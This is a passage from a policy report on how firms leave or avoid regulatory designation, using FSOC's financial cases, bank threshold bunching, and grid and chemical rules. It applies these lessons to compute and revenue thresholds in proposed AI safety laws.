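Costs are easier to estimate if the duties already exist. A $2 million outside audit would take a tenth of the newcomer's $20 million revenue but almost none of the large lab's $15 billion. The department might still decide the audit was worth the cost, but it would have to say so. It should also record the milder measures it considered, such as limiting the hacking features to vetted customers. Hegseth's failure to do this was one reason the court in California ruled against the designation.

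Finally, the newcomer would need notice and a chance to respond. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) ruled on the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, as a Chinese military company. The listing damaged Hesai's reputation and cut it off from some government contracts, so the Pentagon owed it a fair process. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), the Pentagon had to share the unclassified basis for a proposed designation and let Hesai rebut it before the decision became final. The court found only a procedural error and left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected the error.

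The Anthropic ruling a month later was more lenient about notice because the majority accepted that the Pentagon had to move quickly. A regulator would be unwise to count on that exception, but a process as long as MetLife's 17 months would outlast many models' time at the frontier. A law could let the department impose a short temporary designation in an emergency and hold the hearing within weeks. A written hearing may be enough, since the Hesai decision did not require a courtroom-style one.

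### Reviewing a classified threshold

A court would currently have little to review in the NSA's secret threshold for covered frontier models, because a developer that crosses it takes on no duties. That would change if Congress imposed duties on those developers.

Courts already review designations that rest partly on secret evidence. When the State Department labels a group a foreign terrorist organisation, it must normally disclose the unclassified material first and let the group answer it. A judge can then read the classified part in private. But the legal test for a terrorist organisation is public, so the group knows what it has to disprove. With the NSA's threshold, the test itself is secret. A developer could not tell how far its model exceeded the threshold, or whether the agency had changed the threshold since testing a rival's model. MetLife won by comparing what FSOC did with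 what FSOC had published, but a developer could not make that comparison with an unpublished threshold.

A judge could privately compare the score with the threshold. That would catch an arithmetic mistake or an inconsistent standard, but it would be unlikely to reveal a badly designed test, because the judge would hear only from the agency that designed it.

Much of the secrecy is probably unnecessary for review. Publishing the NSA's tasks would help developers train for them, but the agency could disclose the kinds of ability it tests, how many attempts a model gets, what tools the testers add and how it turns results into a decision. It could also give a developer a record of how that developer's model performed, with the sensitive details removed. The newcomer could then argue, without revealing the threshold, that the agency had tested an unreleased version without its safeguards or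 had let an expert do the hard part.

For the remaining secrets, Congress could let lawyers and technical experts with security clearances see the full record on the developer's behalf, or have a separate government laboratory repeat the test. Access would matter most to small developers. Anthropic spent 18 months getting a Top Secret clearance for its facilities before the dispute began, so it may already employ people who could read a classified threshold. A small developer probably doesn't, and would need the court or the government to provide someone who can.

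## How financial firms shed a designation by shrinking or restructuring

MetLife got out of its designation by winning in court, while the other three companies designated by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) persuaded the council to release them. FSOC must review each designation at least once a year. It must rescind a designation if it decides, by the same two-thirds vote required to designate, that the company no longer meets the legal standard.

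GE Capital had sold most of its business and nearly stopped borrowing short-term by the time it lost its designation. AIG and Prudential had changed less when they lost theirs, but FSOC had revised its view of how their customers would behave in a panic. Several banks escaped or tried to escape stricter rules mainly by changing their legal structure.

### GE Capital

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designated GE Capital in 2013 largely because of its short-term borrowing. The company was the country's biggest issuer of commercial paper, a kind of short-term debt that money market funds buy. In April 2015 its parent, the industrial group General Electric (GE), announced that it would sell most of GE Capital and keep the parts that financed aircraft, energy projects and GE's own customers. FSOC (2016) compared GE Capital before and after the sales.

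| | End of 2012 | Early 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $265 billion | −52% |
| Loans and leases | $277 billion | $72 billion | −74% |
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion | −86% |
| of which commercial paper | $43 billion | $5 billion | −88% |
| Cash and other highly liquid assets | $57 billion | $77 billion | +35% |

FSOC reexamined the three ways it had thought GE Capital's distress could spread. Creditors had less to lose, and money market funds no longer held the company's commercial paper. A rushed sale of assets was less likely because GE Capital now had enough liquid assets to cover its short-term funding and all its long-term debt due within a year. It had also stopped lending to American consumers and small businesses, so fewer customers would be left without a provider, although it was still one of the leading aircraft lessors.

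FSOC voted unanimously on June 28, 2016, with one member recused, to rescind GE Capital's designation. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew said this showed that designation is "a two-way process" (U.S. Treasury Department, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation*, 2016).

There is a good case for Lew's view. FSOC had told GE Capital which risks worried it, and from early 2015 the company met FSOC's staff to discuss how its plans would reduce them. Short-term funding then fell much faster than total assets, so the company had made its deepest cuts where the risk was greatest rather than simply shrinking. FSOC's 2026 proposal would give companies a chance to make such changes before designation.

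It is less clear how much of this the designation caused. GE Capital gave four reasons for selling: a harder market for large lenders without deposits, signs that other owners would value the assets more, good prices, and a closer fit with GE's industrial businesses. It did not mention designation, though stricter regulation may have contributed to the harder market. GE Capital had also begun selling assets in 2013, the year FSOC designated it.

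Some of the improvements were also weaker than they looked. In 2012 GE Capital had $49 billion in credit lines from 54 financial institutions. By 2016 it had replaced them with a single $42 billion line from GE. But GE had its own credit lines with 44 institutions, and GE Capital could draw on them without conditions. FSOC acknowledged that the lenders were still indirectly exposed.

GE had also taken over or guaranteed most of GE Capital's debt. This protected creditors as long as GE stayed healthy, but it moved part of the risk to an industrial company that FSOC could not ordinarily designate. In January 2018 GE disclosed that an old insurance business inside GE Capital would need about $15 billion in extra reserves over seven years. GE's own finances were deteriorating at the time, so the guarantee was losing value when creditors might need it. No wider panic followed, which suggests FSOC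 was right about the size of the remaining threat.

After its release from designation, GE Capital had no American regulator for the company as a whole. British regulators supervised its foreign operations, and Kansas regulators supervised its American insurance business.

#### Where the businesses went

GE Capital sold about $272 billion of assets between the end of 2012 and early 2016. This included Synchrony, a credit card lender with $87 billion in assets, which became an independent company. GE Capital also sold $99 billion of business lending and leasing, $50 billion of commercial property assets, $24 billion of consumer finance outside banks and $14 billion of foreign bank assets.

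Most of these loans still existed after the sales, so the default risk had moved to the buyers. Whether the danger to the financial system moved too depends on how the buyers funded themselves. A lender that finances loans with commercial paper may have to sell them within weeks, at whatever price it can get, if investors refuse to renew the paper. An owner funded by insured deposits or pension contributions can hold the same loans until borrowers repay them.

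Many of the buyers were owners of this kind. Synchrony relied mainly on deposits and stayed under Federal Reserve supervision. Wells Fargo, a global systemically important bank, bought a large part of the business lending, and Canada's national pension fund manager bought a unit that lent to companies owned by private equity firms. The sales therefore probably removed much of the run risk, but they also made Wells Fargo a little bigger and moved some lending to where American regulators could see less of it. FSOC's published explanation covers what GE Capital sold but includes almost nothing about the buyers.

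### AIG and Prudential

FSOC reviewed AIG's designation in 2014 and 2015 and kept it both times. In November 2016, AIG told FSOC that it was not contesting the designation that year. In July 2017, under a new administration, AIG asked FSOC to remove the designation, and FSOC did so that September.

AIG had done most of its shrinking before the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designated it. According to FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis*, AIG's assets fell from $1,048 billion in 2007 to $549 billion in 2012, and then only to $498 billion by 2016. Its debt fell by 58 percent, from $73 billion in 2012 to $31 billion in 2016. More than half of that drop came from selling the aircraft lessor ILFC, whose buyer took on its debts.

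Some of the later reductions were real and relevant. AIG had lent out $82 billion of securities in 2007, one of the activities that drained its cash in the crisis. The figure was $8.2 billion in 2012 and $2.4 billion in 2016. But by FSOC's own account, obligations of this kind were small next to the life insurance policies and annuities that customers could cash in. (An annuity is a contract that pays the holder an income, usually in retirement.)

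#### A new view of panics

FSOC changed its view of how AIG's customers would behave in a crisis, though the products AIG had sold them had changed little. In 2013 it concluded that in a severe enough crisis, customers would withdraw their money regardless of surrender charges and taxes. In 2017 it gave more weight to those costs and to how customers had behaved when other insurers failed, so it expected fewer withdrawals and therefore fewer forced sales of the bonds AIG held.

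This assumption is hard to settle because customers who keep their annuities through a mild crisis may still cash them in during a severe one. In a hypothetical case, a customer has a $100,000 annuity and would lose $7,000 by cashing it in. If she thinks there is a 5 percent chance of losing half her money by staying, her expected loss from staying is $2,500, so she stays. If she thinks the chance is 30 percent, her expected loss is $15,000, so she leaves.

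Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, made this objection in a statement that the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) published with the decision. He argued that FSOC had relied on the failures of much smaller insurers in periods of moderate stress. He also thought AIG's annuity business had grown since 2013.

Richard Cordray, the head of the consumer protection bureau, said GE Capital had set out to reduce its risks, whereas AIG had become smaller because "its business model blew up". The reason AIG shrank matters less than Cordray suggests, since the company is just as small either way. But its history does weaken the majority's comparisons with the AIG of 2007, because when FSOC designated the company, it already knew about most of the changes since 2007.

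The third dissenter, the housing regulator Melvin Watt, objected that FSOC had considered only the distress standard, without separately ruling out the activities standard.

Members of the majority also differed in their reasons. Mark McWatters, the credit union regulator, thought the new analysis of forced sales was more nuanced and probably more accurate. He argued that FSOC would not designate AIG if it encountered the firm as an unknown "Company X". Keith Noreika, the acting bank regulator, opposed designating individual nonbank companies at all and wrote, "It is good we are getting out of that line of business". Yellen (2017) voted for release but defended the original designation as sensible in *Statement of Chair Janet L. Yellen*. Outside FSOC, Gelzinis (2017) opposed the release in *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake*, while acknowledging that AIG was much smaller and simpler than at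 the height of the crisis.

#### Six votes out of nine, or out of ten

The vote was six to three, and the tenth member, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had recused himself. The law requires two-thirds of the members "then serving". Six votes are two-thirds of nine but only 60 percent of ten, so the result depended on whether the recused chairman counted. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin ruled that a recused member was not serving for that vote. Watt disagreed and argued that releasing the firm required seven votes.

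FSOC settled the question by a simple majority, with members backing Mnuchin's reading by the same six-to-three vote, according to the minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2017). Mnuchin then declared AIG's designation rescinded. The ruling also makes it easier to designate a company when a member is recused.

#### Prudential grew

Prudential's assets rose 17 percent between 2012 and 2017, to $832 billion. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2018) conceded that some aspects of its business had "not changed materially". Prudential had increased its use of derivatives and securities lending.

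But it had also become better able to absorb losses. Its equity rose 38 percent and its long-term debt fell 31 percent. Part of the growth in its assets was in separate accounts, where customers mostly bear the investment losses. New Jersey had also gained new powers to supervise the whole insurance group. FSOC again relied heavily on a new analysis of withdrawals, and concluded that even severe examples did not point to a significant risk of disruptive asset sales.

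This time the vote was unanimous. In *Views of the Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency*, Watt (2018) repeated his complaint about the missing review of Prudential's activities, but he voted to release the company because he thought it would have passed the review. Americans for Financial Reform's *Regulators were wrong to remove Prudential Financial* (2018) objected that FSOC had freed the last of the four companies from Federal Reserve oversight.

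FSOC may have lowered its standards in both releases. Or it may have corrected a mistake, since its insurance expert had said in 2013 that the case against Prudential depended on an implausible run. The evidence doesn't settle this, because no insurer of that size has gone through such a run without a rescue. Either way, most of what changed was FSOC's estimate of the danger.

### MetLife and Brighthouse

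In January 2016, while its lawsuit was undecided, MetLife announced that it would separate most of its American retail business. The new company, Brighthouse Financial, would have about $240 billion in assets. According to American Banker's *MetLife Weighs Retail IPO as CEO Seeks Less Oversight*, chief executive Steven Kandarian said the risk of higher capital requirements "contributed to our decision". In a statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *Advisers shouldn’t sweat MetLife’s U.S. retail split*, he said an independent company would have a "reduced capital and compliance burden".

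MetLife won its lawsuit in March 2016 but still went ahead with the separation, completing it in August 2017 (MetLife, 2017). This suggests it also had business reasons for separating, although the government's appeal was still pending and could have restored the designation.

When an insurer splits up, its policies remain in force. Suppose an insurer that would have to sell $60 billion of bonds in a panic splits into two that would each have to sell $30 billion. If they get into trouble at different times, each failure does less damage, though there are now two companies that can fail. If a stock market crash hits both at once, they still sell a total of $60 billion. Insurers that sell annuities can easily get into trouble together, because annuities often guarantee customers a return regardless of how the market performs.

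The separation made MetLife simpler and kept losses at Brighthouse from falling directly on MetLife. But a regulator that looked at each company alone would see two moderate risks and could miss that they were closely linked.

### Zions and the "Hotel California" rule

During the 2008 crisis, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies, which brought them under Federal Reserve supervision and gave them better access to its support. Congress did not want large firms to give up that status once the danger had passed, so it included a presumption in section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act. A bank holding company that took government capital and had at least $50 billion in assets on January 1, 2010 is treated as designated if it changes its legal form. Lawyers call this the "Hotel California" rule, after the Eagles song about a hotel that guests can never leave.

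Zions Bancorporation, based in Utah, had $51 billion in assets, just enough to meet the size threshold. It had received $1.4 billion in federal bailout money and repaid it in 2012. In 2018 it decided to merge its holding company into its bank, which already held 99.7 percent of the group's assets. The merger would end the Federal Reserve's supervision of the holding company but leave the group's loans, deposits and customers almost unchanged.

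The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) granted Zions's appeal against the presumption in September 2018. FSOC (2018) found that Zions, with $66 billion in assets, ranked last for systemic importance among the 40 large banking groups that had filed the relevant data. It had few links to other large financial firms and no foreign operations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had assigned ten examiners to the bank and would keep supervising it.

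Refusing the appeal would have left Zions facing tougher rules without a holding company than with one, although its business was the same. In May 2018 Congress had raised the main asset threshold for stricter standards to $250 billion, but the standards still applied to designated nonbank companies of any size.

The surviving bank had never been a bank holding company itself, so a narrow reading of section 117 might have excluded it. FSOC held that the section covers any successor, because otherwise a company could escape it by choosing which of its legal entities survived a merger. But FSOC let Zions appeal before completing the merger, so the company did not have to carry out an expensive reorganisation without knowing the result.

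### Barclays and Deutsche Bank

Two European banks restructured in a similar way to avoid a capital requirement. Since 2001 the Federal Reserve had excused the American holding companies of well-capitalised foreign banks from its capital rules, on the theory that the parent would support them. The Dodd-Frank Act ended this exemption from July 2015. The new requirement applied to bank holding companies (companies that controlled an American bank).

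Barclays had an American holding company that owned a large investment bank and a much smaller credit card bank. In 2010 it moved the card bank elsewhere in the group. The holding company no longer controlled a bank, so it stopped being a bank holding company and an upcoming capital requirement would not apply to it. Deutsche Bank did much the same in 2012 with Taunus, an American holding company with roughly $350 billion in assets. Neither reorganisation required the investment bank to sell assets or borrow less.

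The banks had a reasonable defence. British and German regulators already required each group to hold capital against its worldwide business, and money that had to stay in America could not help a subsidiary in trouble elsewhere. The Federal Reserve, which had lent heavily to the American operations of foreign banks in 2008, worried that a foreign parent might be unable or unwilling to send help in a crisis.

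The Federal Reserve responded in February 2014 with a rule that required any foreign bank with at least $50 billion in American assets outside its branches to put almost all its American subsidiaries under one intermediate holding company by July 2016. That company had to meet American capital requirements whether or not it owned a bank, so moving the card bank or the trust bank no longer avoided them. Deutsche Bank used Taunus, by then renamed, as its intermediate holding company.

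The rule left out branches, which are legally part of the foreign parent, so a bank could still reduce the figure the rule used by booking business through its New York branch.

### The power over evasion

Section 113(c) of the Dodd-Frank Act is a broader provision against this sort of manoeuvre. A lender could try to escape FSOC's 85 percent test for financial companies by buying enough factories. FSOC can still act if the company's financial activities threaten financial stability and the company "is organized or operates in such a manner as to evade" the law, as quoted by the Mercatus Center. Under FSOC's regulation, *Anti-evasion provision*, the Federal Reserve would then supervise the company's financial activities and would not have to oversee the factories.

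FSOC appears never to have used this anti-evasion power. All four of its nonbank designations relied on its ordinary designation power. Perhaps the provision has deterred companies from trying to evade designation, but it would also be hard to apply. A company can nearly always offer a business reason for a reorganisation, as GE Capital did for its sales. The wording may not require proof of a bad motive, but no court has had to decide. FSOC would also need to show that the activities were dangerous, which is difficult even when evasion is not in dispute.

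Section 117 and the 2014 rule are easier to enforce because neither depends on why a company reorganised. Section 117 required Zions to show that it was safe, and the 2014 rule required Deutsche Bank to count its American assets.

### Telling risk reduction from avoidance

A regulator can judge a firm's exit from designation by checking whether the quantity that causes harm fell, or whether the firm changed only the quantity or legal form that the law measures.

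| Firm | What changed | What happened to the source of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | Sold most of its business and reorganised | Short-term funding fell by 86 percent | Mostly risk reduction |
| AIG | Sold businesses and cut debt | Securities lending fell, but customers could still withdraw large sums | Some risk reduction, and a new analysis |
| Prudential | Raised equity and cut long-term debt | The company grew, but could absorb more losses | Some risk reduction, and a new analysis |
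| MetLife | Became two companies | The policies remained, in separate companies | Depends on whether both would fail together |
| Zions | Removed its holding company | Unchanged, but already low | Harmless change of form |
| Barclays and Deutsche Bank | Moved a bank within the group | Unchanged | Avoidance of the capital rule |

Zions shows why the regulator must also ask how much danger a company posed in the first place. A company that was never much of a threat has little risk to reduce, and keeping it under special rules because it changed its legal form would be pointless.

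The test works best if the regulator names the source of harm when it designates the company. FSOC did this fairly well for GE Capital, which could then see what to cut. The regulator should also measure the source of harm across the whole corporate group, including guarantees and credit lines from the parent. Likewise, if an AI developer moved a dangerous model into a sister company, the regulator should still count it.

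Sales to outsiders are harder to judge, because the source of harm can move from the seller and build up in the buyer. AIG sold its aircraft lessor to AerCap, a rival based in Ireland, in 2014, and GE sold AerCap its own aircraft leasing business in 2021. The sales made AIG and GE smaller and simpler, but they also made AerCap by far the largest company in the industry. An aircraft lessor may not be much of a threat to the financial system, but a review of AIG or GE Capital alone would not have shown whether AerCap was one.

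## How firms stay below a numerical threshold

A firm near a numerical threshold can often stay below it without restructuring, which is slow and expensive. It can grow a little more slowly and settle just below the threshold, which economists call bunching, or reduce the measured quantity for a few days around the date when regulators measure it, which they call window dressing. Researchers have found both among banks. Power companies and chemical plants have also adjusted to thresholds, sometimes in ways that made the public safer.

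### Banks that grow more slowly

Researchers detect bunching by comparing the number of firms just below a threshold with the number expected from the rest of the size distribution. Suppose the threshold is $10 billion in assets, and the expected numbers are 20 banks between $9 billion and $10 billion and 17 between $10 billion and $11 billion. If there are 28 banks in the lower range and 9 in the upper, about eight banks are probably keeping their assets below $10 billion to avoid crossing the threshold.

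Some of the clearest evidence comes from small banks. In 1995 regulators changed how they enforced the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods where they take deposits. Examiners began evaluating banks with less than $250 million in year-end assets every five years instead of every two, and those banks did not have to disclose where their small business loans went. Cespedes (2022) found significant bunching just below $250 million. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022), the bunching lasted from 1996 to 2004, and there was none before the reform or at comparison values of $150 million and $350 million, so a general habit of stopping at round numbers can't explain it. Banks near the threshold also rejected more loan applications in low- and moderate-income areas, although the law was meant to encourage lending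 there.

The Dodd-Frank Act created a bigger jump in regulation at $10 billion in assets, where banks faced consumer protection examinations, annual stress tests and a cap on their debit card fees. At first, most of the evidence that banks avoided the threshold was anecdotal. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, offered some systematic evidence. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson's *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (2018) found that banks just below the Act's thresholds expanded their assets and loans more slowly. Federal Reserve economists also found signs of suppressed growth, according to *US banks duck below asset thresholds to avoid rules*.

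Many banks seem to have delayed crossing the $10 billion threshold rather than given up on it. They slowed their growth as they approached it, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, then grew faster again as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. Most of the extra costs start at the threshold, so a bank that has to pay them anyway has reason to grow well past it. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, criticises fixed thresholds partly because they speed up consolidation.

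The amount of bunching can also indicate how costly the rules are, since a bank would not give up profitable growth to avoid a trivial burden. In *Watch What They Do*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao used this reasoning to estimate that the rules starting at $10 billion cost banks the equivalent of a 0.41 percent tax on annual profits, and that the rules starting at $50 billion added another 0.11 percent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total came to $4.16 million a year, or the salaries of 52 compliance officers. This is modest for a bank of that size, so even fairly cheap rules can change behaviour near a threshold.

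After regulators removed the $50 billion threshold in 2019, bunching below it declined, and new bunching appeared just below $100 billion and $250 billion. This is strong evidence that the thresholds caused the bunching. But bunching is a fairly minor problem for financial stability, because a bank that stops at $9.8 billion is about as risky as one that reaches $10.2 billion. It mostly harms customers who don't get loans.

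### Banks that shrink in December

Window dressing is a more serious problem because it can hide risks at the largest banks. Supervisors have calculated the score for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) from a single day's figures at the end of the year, and a bank's capital surcharge jumps when its score crosses into a higher bucket.

Suppose a bank has a score of 232, two points above the bottom of bucket 2, and holds 3 percent of all privately traded derivatives in the sample. Derivatives count for 6.67 percent of the score, so its holdings contribute 20 points. If the bank cuts those holdings by 16 percent in late December, its score falls by about 3 points to 229, in bucket 1. Its surcharge drops from 1.5 to 1 percent of risk-weighted assets. If those assets are €500 billion, the bank needs €2.5 billion less capital, and it can rebuild its derivatives business in January.

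In *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) tested whether banks cut their derivatives at year-end to stay in a lower surcharge bucket. They used quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 for 70 banks that held 97 percent of the world's privately traded derivatives. Customers also trade less over the holidays, so a year-end drop alone would be weak evidence. They therefore compared banks close to a bucket boundary, which had the most to gain, with banks further away, before and after the surcharges began in 2016. The two groups behaved similarly before the surcharges, but afterwards the banks near a boundary cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end.

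Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end drop to the G-SIB rules, which is €30 trillion, or about 5 percent of global activity. These are notional amounts, the sums used to calculate derivative payments, and are far larger than what banks could lose. The results for repos (short-term loans backed by securities) were in the same direction but statistically weaker.

The effect on most scores is small. Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, report that earlier studies put it at between 6 and 20 points. They made their own estimate for 18 large European banks by comparing official scores with averages for the first three quarters of each year. The official scores were 7 points too low on average for the eight G-SIBs in the group, and up to 38 points too low in individual cases. A bucket is 100 points wide, so a difference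 of 7 matters only to a bank near a boundary, but some banks were near one. Garcia and colleagues (2023), cited by Naylor and colleagues, estimated that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 European banks got lower capital requirements because of year-end reductions, and that three of them avoided designation.

Because the score is relative, when one bank shrinks, every other bank's score rises. SUERF's *Is window dressing by banks systemically important* points out that this gives each bank a further reason to shrink. Even if the effects on the banks' scores cancel out, customers may have trouble finding a bank to trade with in late December.

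The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disputes this evidence. Its *GSIB scores and window dressing* argues that American data from 2018 to 2023 show no clear case of systematic window dressing. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying European results to American banks. But all the Forum's data come from after the surcharges began, so it could not make the before-and-after comparison that is the international study's strongest evidence.

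#### Measuring more often

The obvious remedy is to average the figures over the year. Torstensson and Welz report that repo volumes fall by about 25 percent in the days before year-end and by 12.5 percent before other quarter-ends, then take a week or more to recover. The table applies those declines to a hypothetical bank that normally has €100 billion of repos.

| What the bank reports | Reported repos |
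|---|---|
| December 31 only | €75 billion |
| Average of four quarter-ends | €84 billion |
| Average of twelve month-ends | €95 billion |
| Average of every day | About €99 billion |

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages and tentatively favoured daily ones. Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, objected that daily or monthly figures would be a heavy burden for banks with many foreign subsidiaries. They preferred quarter-end figures, which banks could already report. Using quarter-end figures would remove only about a third of the distortion in repos, as the table shows. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing on October 16, together with a consultation on the rest of the scoring method.

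The Federal Reserve's proposal to average American banks' daily or monthly figures would also make the steps between surcharges smaller. Under its fixed-number score, the surcharge would rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets that dropped below one boundary would then reduce its capital requirement by €0.5 billion instead of €2.5 billion.

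### Power companies that found nothing critical

A firm doesn't need to adjust anything if the rules let it decide whether it is covered. Under the first cyber-security standards for the American power grid, a company that identified no critical assets was exempt from most of the other requirements. In April 2009 Michael Assante, the chief security officer of the grid reliability body NERC, wrote to the industry about a survey in which only 31 percent of separate entities had reported a critical asset. The figure was 29 percent among companies that owned or operated power plants, and even among owners of transmission lines, more than a third had identified none.

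Assante thought many companies had asked whether the grid could survive losing one plant or substation, which it usually can because engineers design it that way. But an attacker could disable several at once, or take control of equipment and misuse it. Assante did not accuse anyone of cheating. He asked companies to start by assuming that every asset was critical and then rule out those that were not, instead of starting with an empty list, though the decision was still theirs.

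The bright-line criteria that federal regulators approved in 2012 took most of that decision away. One covers power plants with a capacity of at least 1,500 megawatts at a single site. Capacity is easy to check and expensive to change, so few owners would shrink a plant to escape the rule.

Power plant owners found a cheaper way to stay below the threshold, which is to divide their control systems. The current version of the rule applies its stricter requirements only to control systems that could disrupt at least 1,500 megawatts within 15 minutes. If a single control system runs a plant's four 500-megawatt units, it can affect 2,000 megawatts and falls under the stricter requirements. If the owner divides it into two separate systems that run two units each, each can affect only 1,000 megawatts, and both fall into the low-impact class. NERC accepts this practice, known as segmentation, as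 long as the systems are really separate.

Segmentation can reduce the danger, even though it looks like a loophole. Someone who breaks into one control system can shut down only half the plant instead of all of it. The megawatt test would not detect a flaw in software that both systems run, but such a flaw makes the benefit smaller, because an attacker who gets into one system can probably get into the other.

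### Chemical plants that kept less on site

Staying below the threshold did more good in chemical security. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required sites to report if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals. The threshold for anhydrous ammonia, a common industrial refrigerant, was 10,000 pounds. The department then decided which sites were at high risk of a terrorist attack or theft, and those sites had to adopt security plans and accept inspections.

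A site could avoid all this by switching to a safer chemical or keeping less of the dangerous one. The department reported that by the mid-2010s, more than 3,000 sites had removed, reduced or changed their stocks. For comparison, about 3,200 sites were in the high-risk class in 2023.

The department's count doesn't show how many sites would have made the change anyway. A site that keeps less ammonia may need more frequent deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto the roads. Still, a site with no ammonia cannot release any. Because the threshold was based on the hazard itself, the cheapest way for a company to get below it also made the site safer.

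Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. After the lapse, the department could no longer require reports or inspect sites, so companies lost a reason to keep their stocks low.

### How this applies to AI thresholds

Nvidia has designed AI chips to stay below a regulatory threshold. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that had both high processing power and a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 chip transferred exactly 600. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but transferred only 400. It later sold the H800, a similarly modified version of its next chip, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The government dropped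 the transfer test in October 2023 and tightened the rules on processing power.

It is less clear whether AI developers also size their training runs to stay below a threshold. Researchers do not appear to have shown that any developer cut a run short, or reported its compute selectively, because of a legal threshold. Such behavior would be hard to detect because bunching studies need many firms near the threshold, and only a handful of models have used 10²⁶ operations. Leading developers often keep their training compute secret, and outside estimates are usually too rough to distinguish 9 × 10²⁵ from 1.1 × 10²⁶. A run can also end just below a threshold because the developer ran out of money or time.

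AI developers have an incentive to stay just below a compute threshold. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and escape California's SB 53. That 6 percent cut would probably make little difference to the model's abilities. A bank that stays below $10 billion gives up business every year, so the AI developer would lose less by bunching. Bunching would also do little for safety, because the slightly smaller model would be almost as dangerous. A limit on dangerous abilities would work more like the chemical rules, because a developer that removed detailed virology from its training data to get below the limit might produce a safer model.

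#### The measurement period

Training compute is a running total, so a developer cannot reduce it for a few days in December. But the developer could stop counting early, for example by treating later training as a separate project. SB 53 addresses this by including fine-tuning in the total.

Revenue is easier to shift from one year to the next. A laboratory on course for $510 million in revenue this year could delay the start of $15 million of contracts from December to January and stay below the $500 million threshold in California and New York. If it is growing quickly, this will work only once. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill, would use a 36-month total, so moving contracts past any single date would not be worthwhile.

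#### More than one measure

Adding a second measure helps only if the rule covers firms that exceed either one. The 2022 chip rule applied only to chips with both high processing power and fast transfer, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing whichever mattered less to its customers. The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act have the same weakness, because they cover only developers that exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on development could stay in the lowest tier by delaying sales.

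A law covering developers that exceeded either threshold would be harder to avoid, but it would also capture companies with large sales and little AI research. Averaging many measures into one score is a compromise. Yet banks scored this way still trimmed their derivatives to lower a measure that made up only a fifteenth of their score.

#### Smaller steps

Firms have less reason to avoid a threshold if little changes when they cross it. American bank rules have many thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* lists changes at $500 million, $1 billion, $3 billion and $5 billion in assets, well below the larger thresholds. An AI law could similarly require a short notice to the government at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, published test results at 10²⁶ and an outside audit at a higher figure.

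This approach has limits. The new bunching below $100 billion and $250 billion suggests that firms will avoid smaller steps too. Outside audits are also harder to phase in than capital requirements, which can rise by a tenth of a percentage point. A developer either has an audit or doesn't, although a regulator could vary how often the audit takes place and how much it covers.

#### Discretion below the line

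A firm gains less by keeping a model just below a threshold if the regulator can designate the model anyway. The European Commission can designate a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, but California cannot designate one trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵. The Commission's power would deter avoidance only if developers expected the Commission to use it. An easy way to make that more likely would be to require a short report on every model above, say, half the threshold, so that the Commission knew which models to examine.

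#### Checking the figures

An honest developer can still report its compute incorrectly. Besides counting parameters and tokens, an engineer can estimate compute from the hardware. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 30,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the engineer has to estimate what share of their capacity the training run used. The total is about 9.1 × 10²⁵ operations at 35 percent, which is below California's threshold, and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 45 percent, which is above it.

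A regulator could determine how much compute a training run used from the developer's logs, and could check the logs against bills from the cloud company that supplied the chips. If the developer runs its own data centre, the regulator could use its electricity bills instead. Regulators need to make these checks soon after training, while the developer still has complete logs and the engineers who ran the job can explain them. Revenue is easier to verify because auditors and tax authorities already check it.

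## How AI developers could restructure out of coverage, and the rules against it

An AI developer could leave a regulated class by splitting itself up, sharing a project with partners, building on someone else's model, training abroad, keeping its best model to itself or giving the model away. There are ordinary business reasons for all of these, and no developer is known to have done any of them to escape a safety law. Current laws work well for a group that spreads its revenue among companies it controls, but less well for independent companies that each do part of the work and for models that nobody sells.

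### Splitting one developer into several

Suppose one company trains models, another sells access to them, and each has annual revenue of $300 million. Under California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so whether the two revenues are combined depends on who controls the companies.

| | Under common control | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue counted for the training company | $600 million | $300 million |
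| California and New York (upper tier above $500 million) | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, with lighter duties |
| EU AI Act | No revenue test, so no change | No revenue test, so no change |

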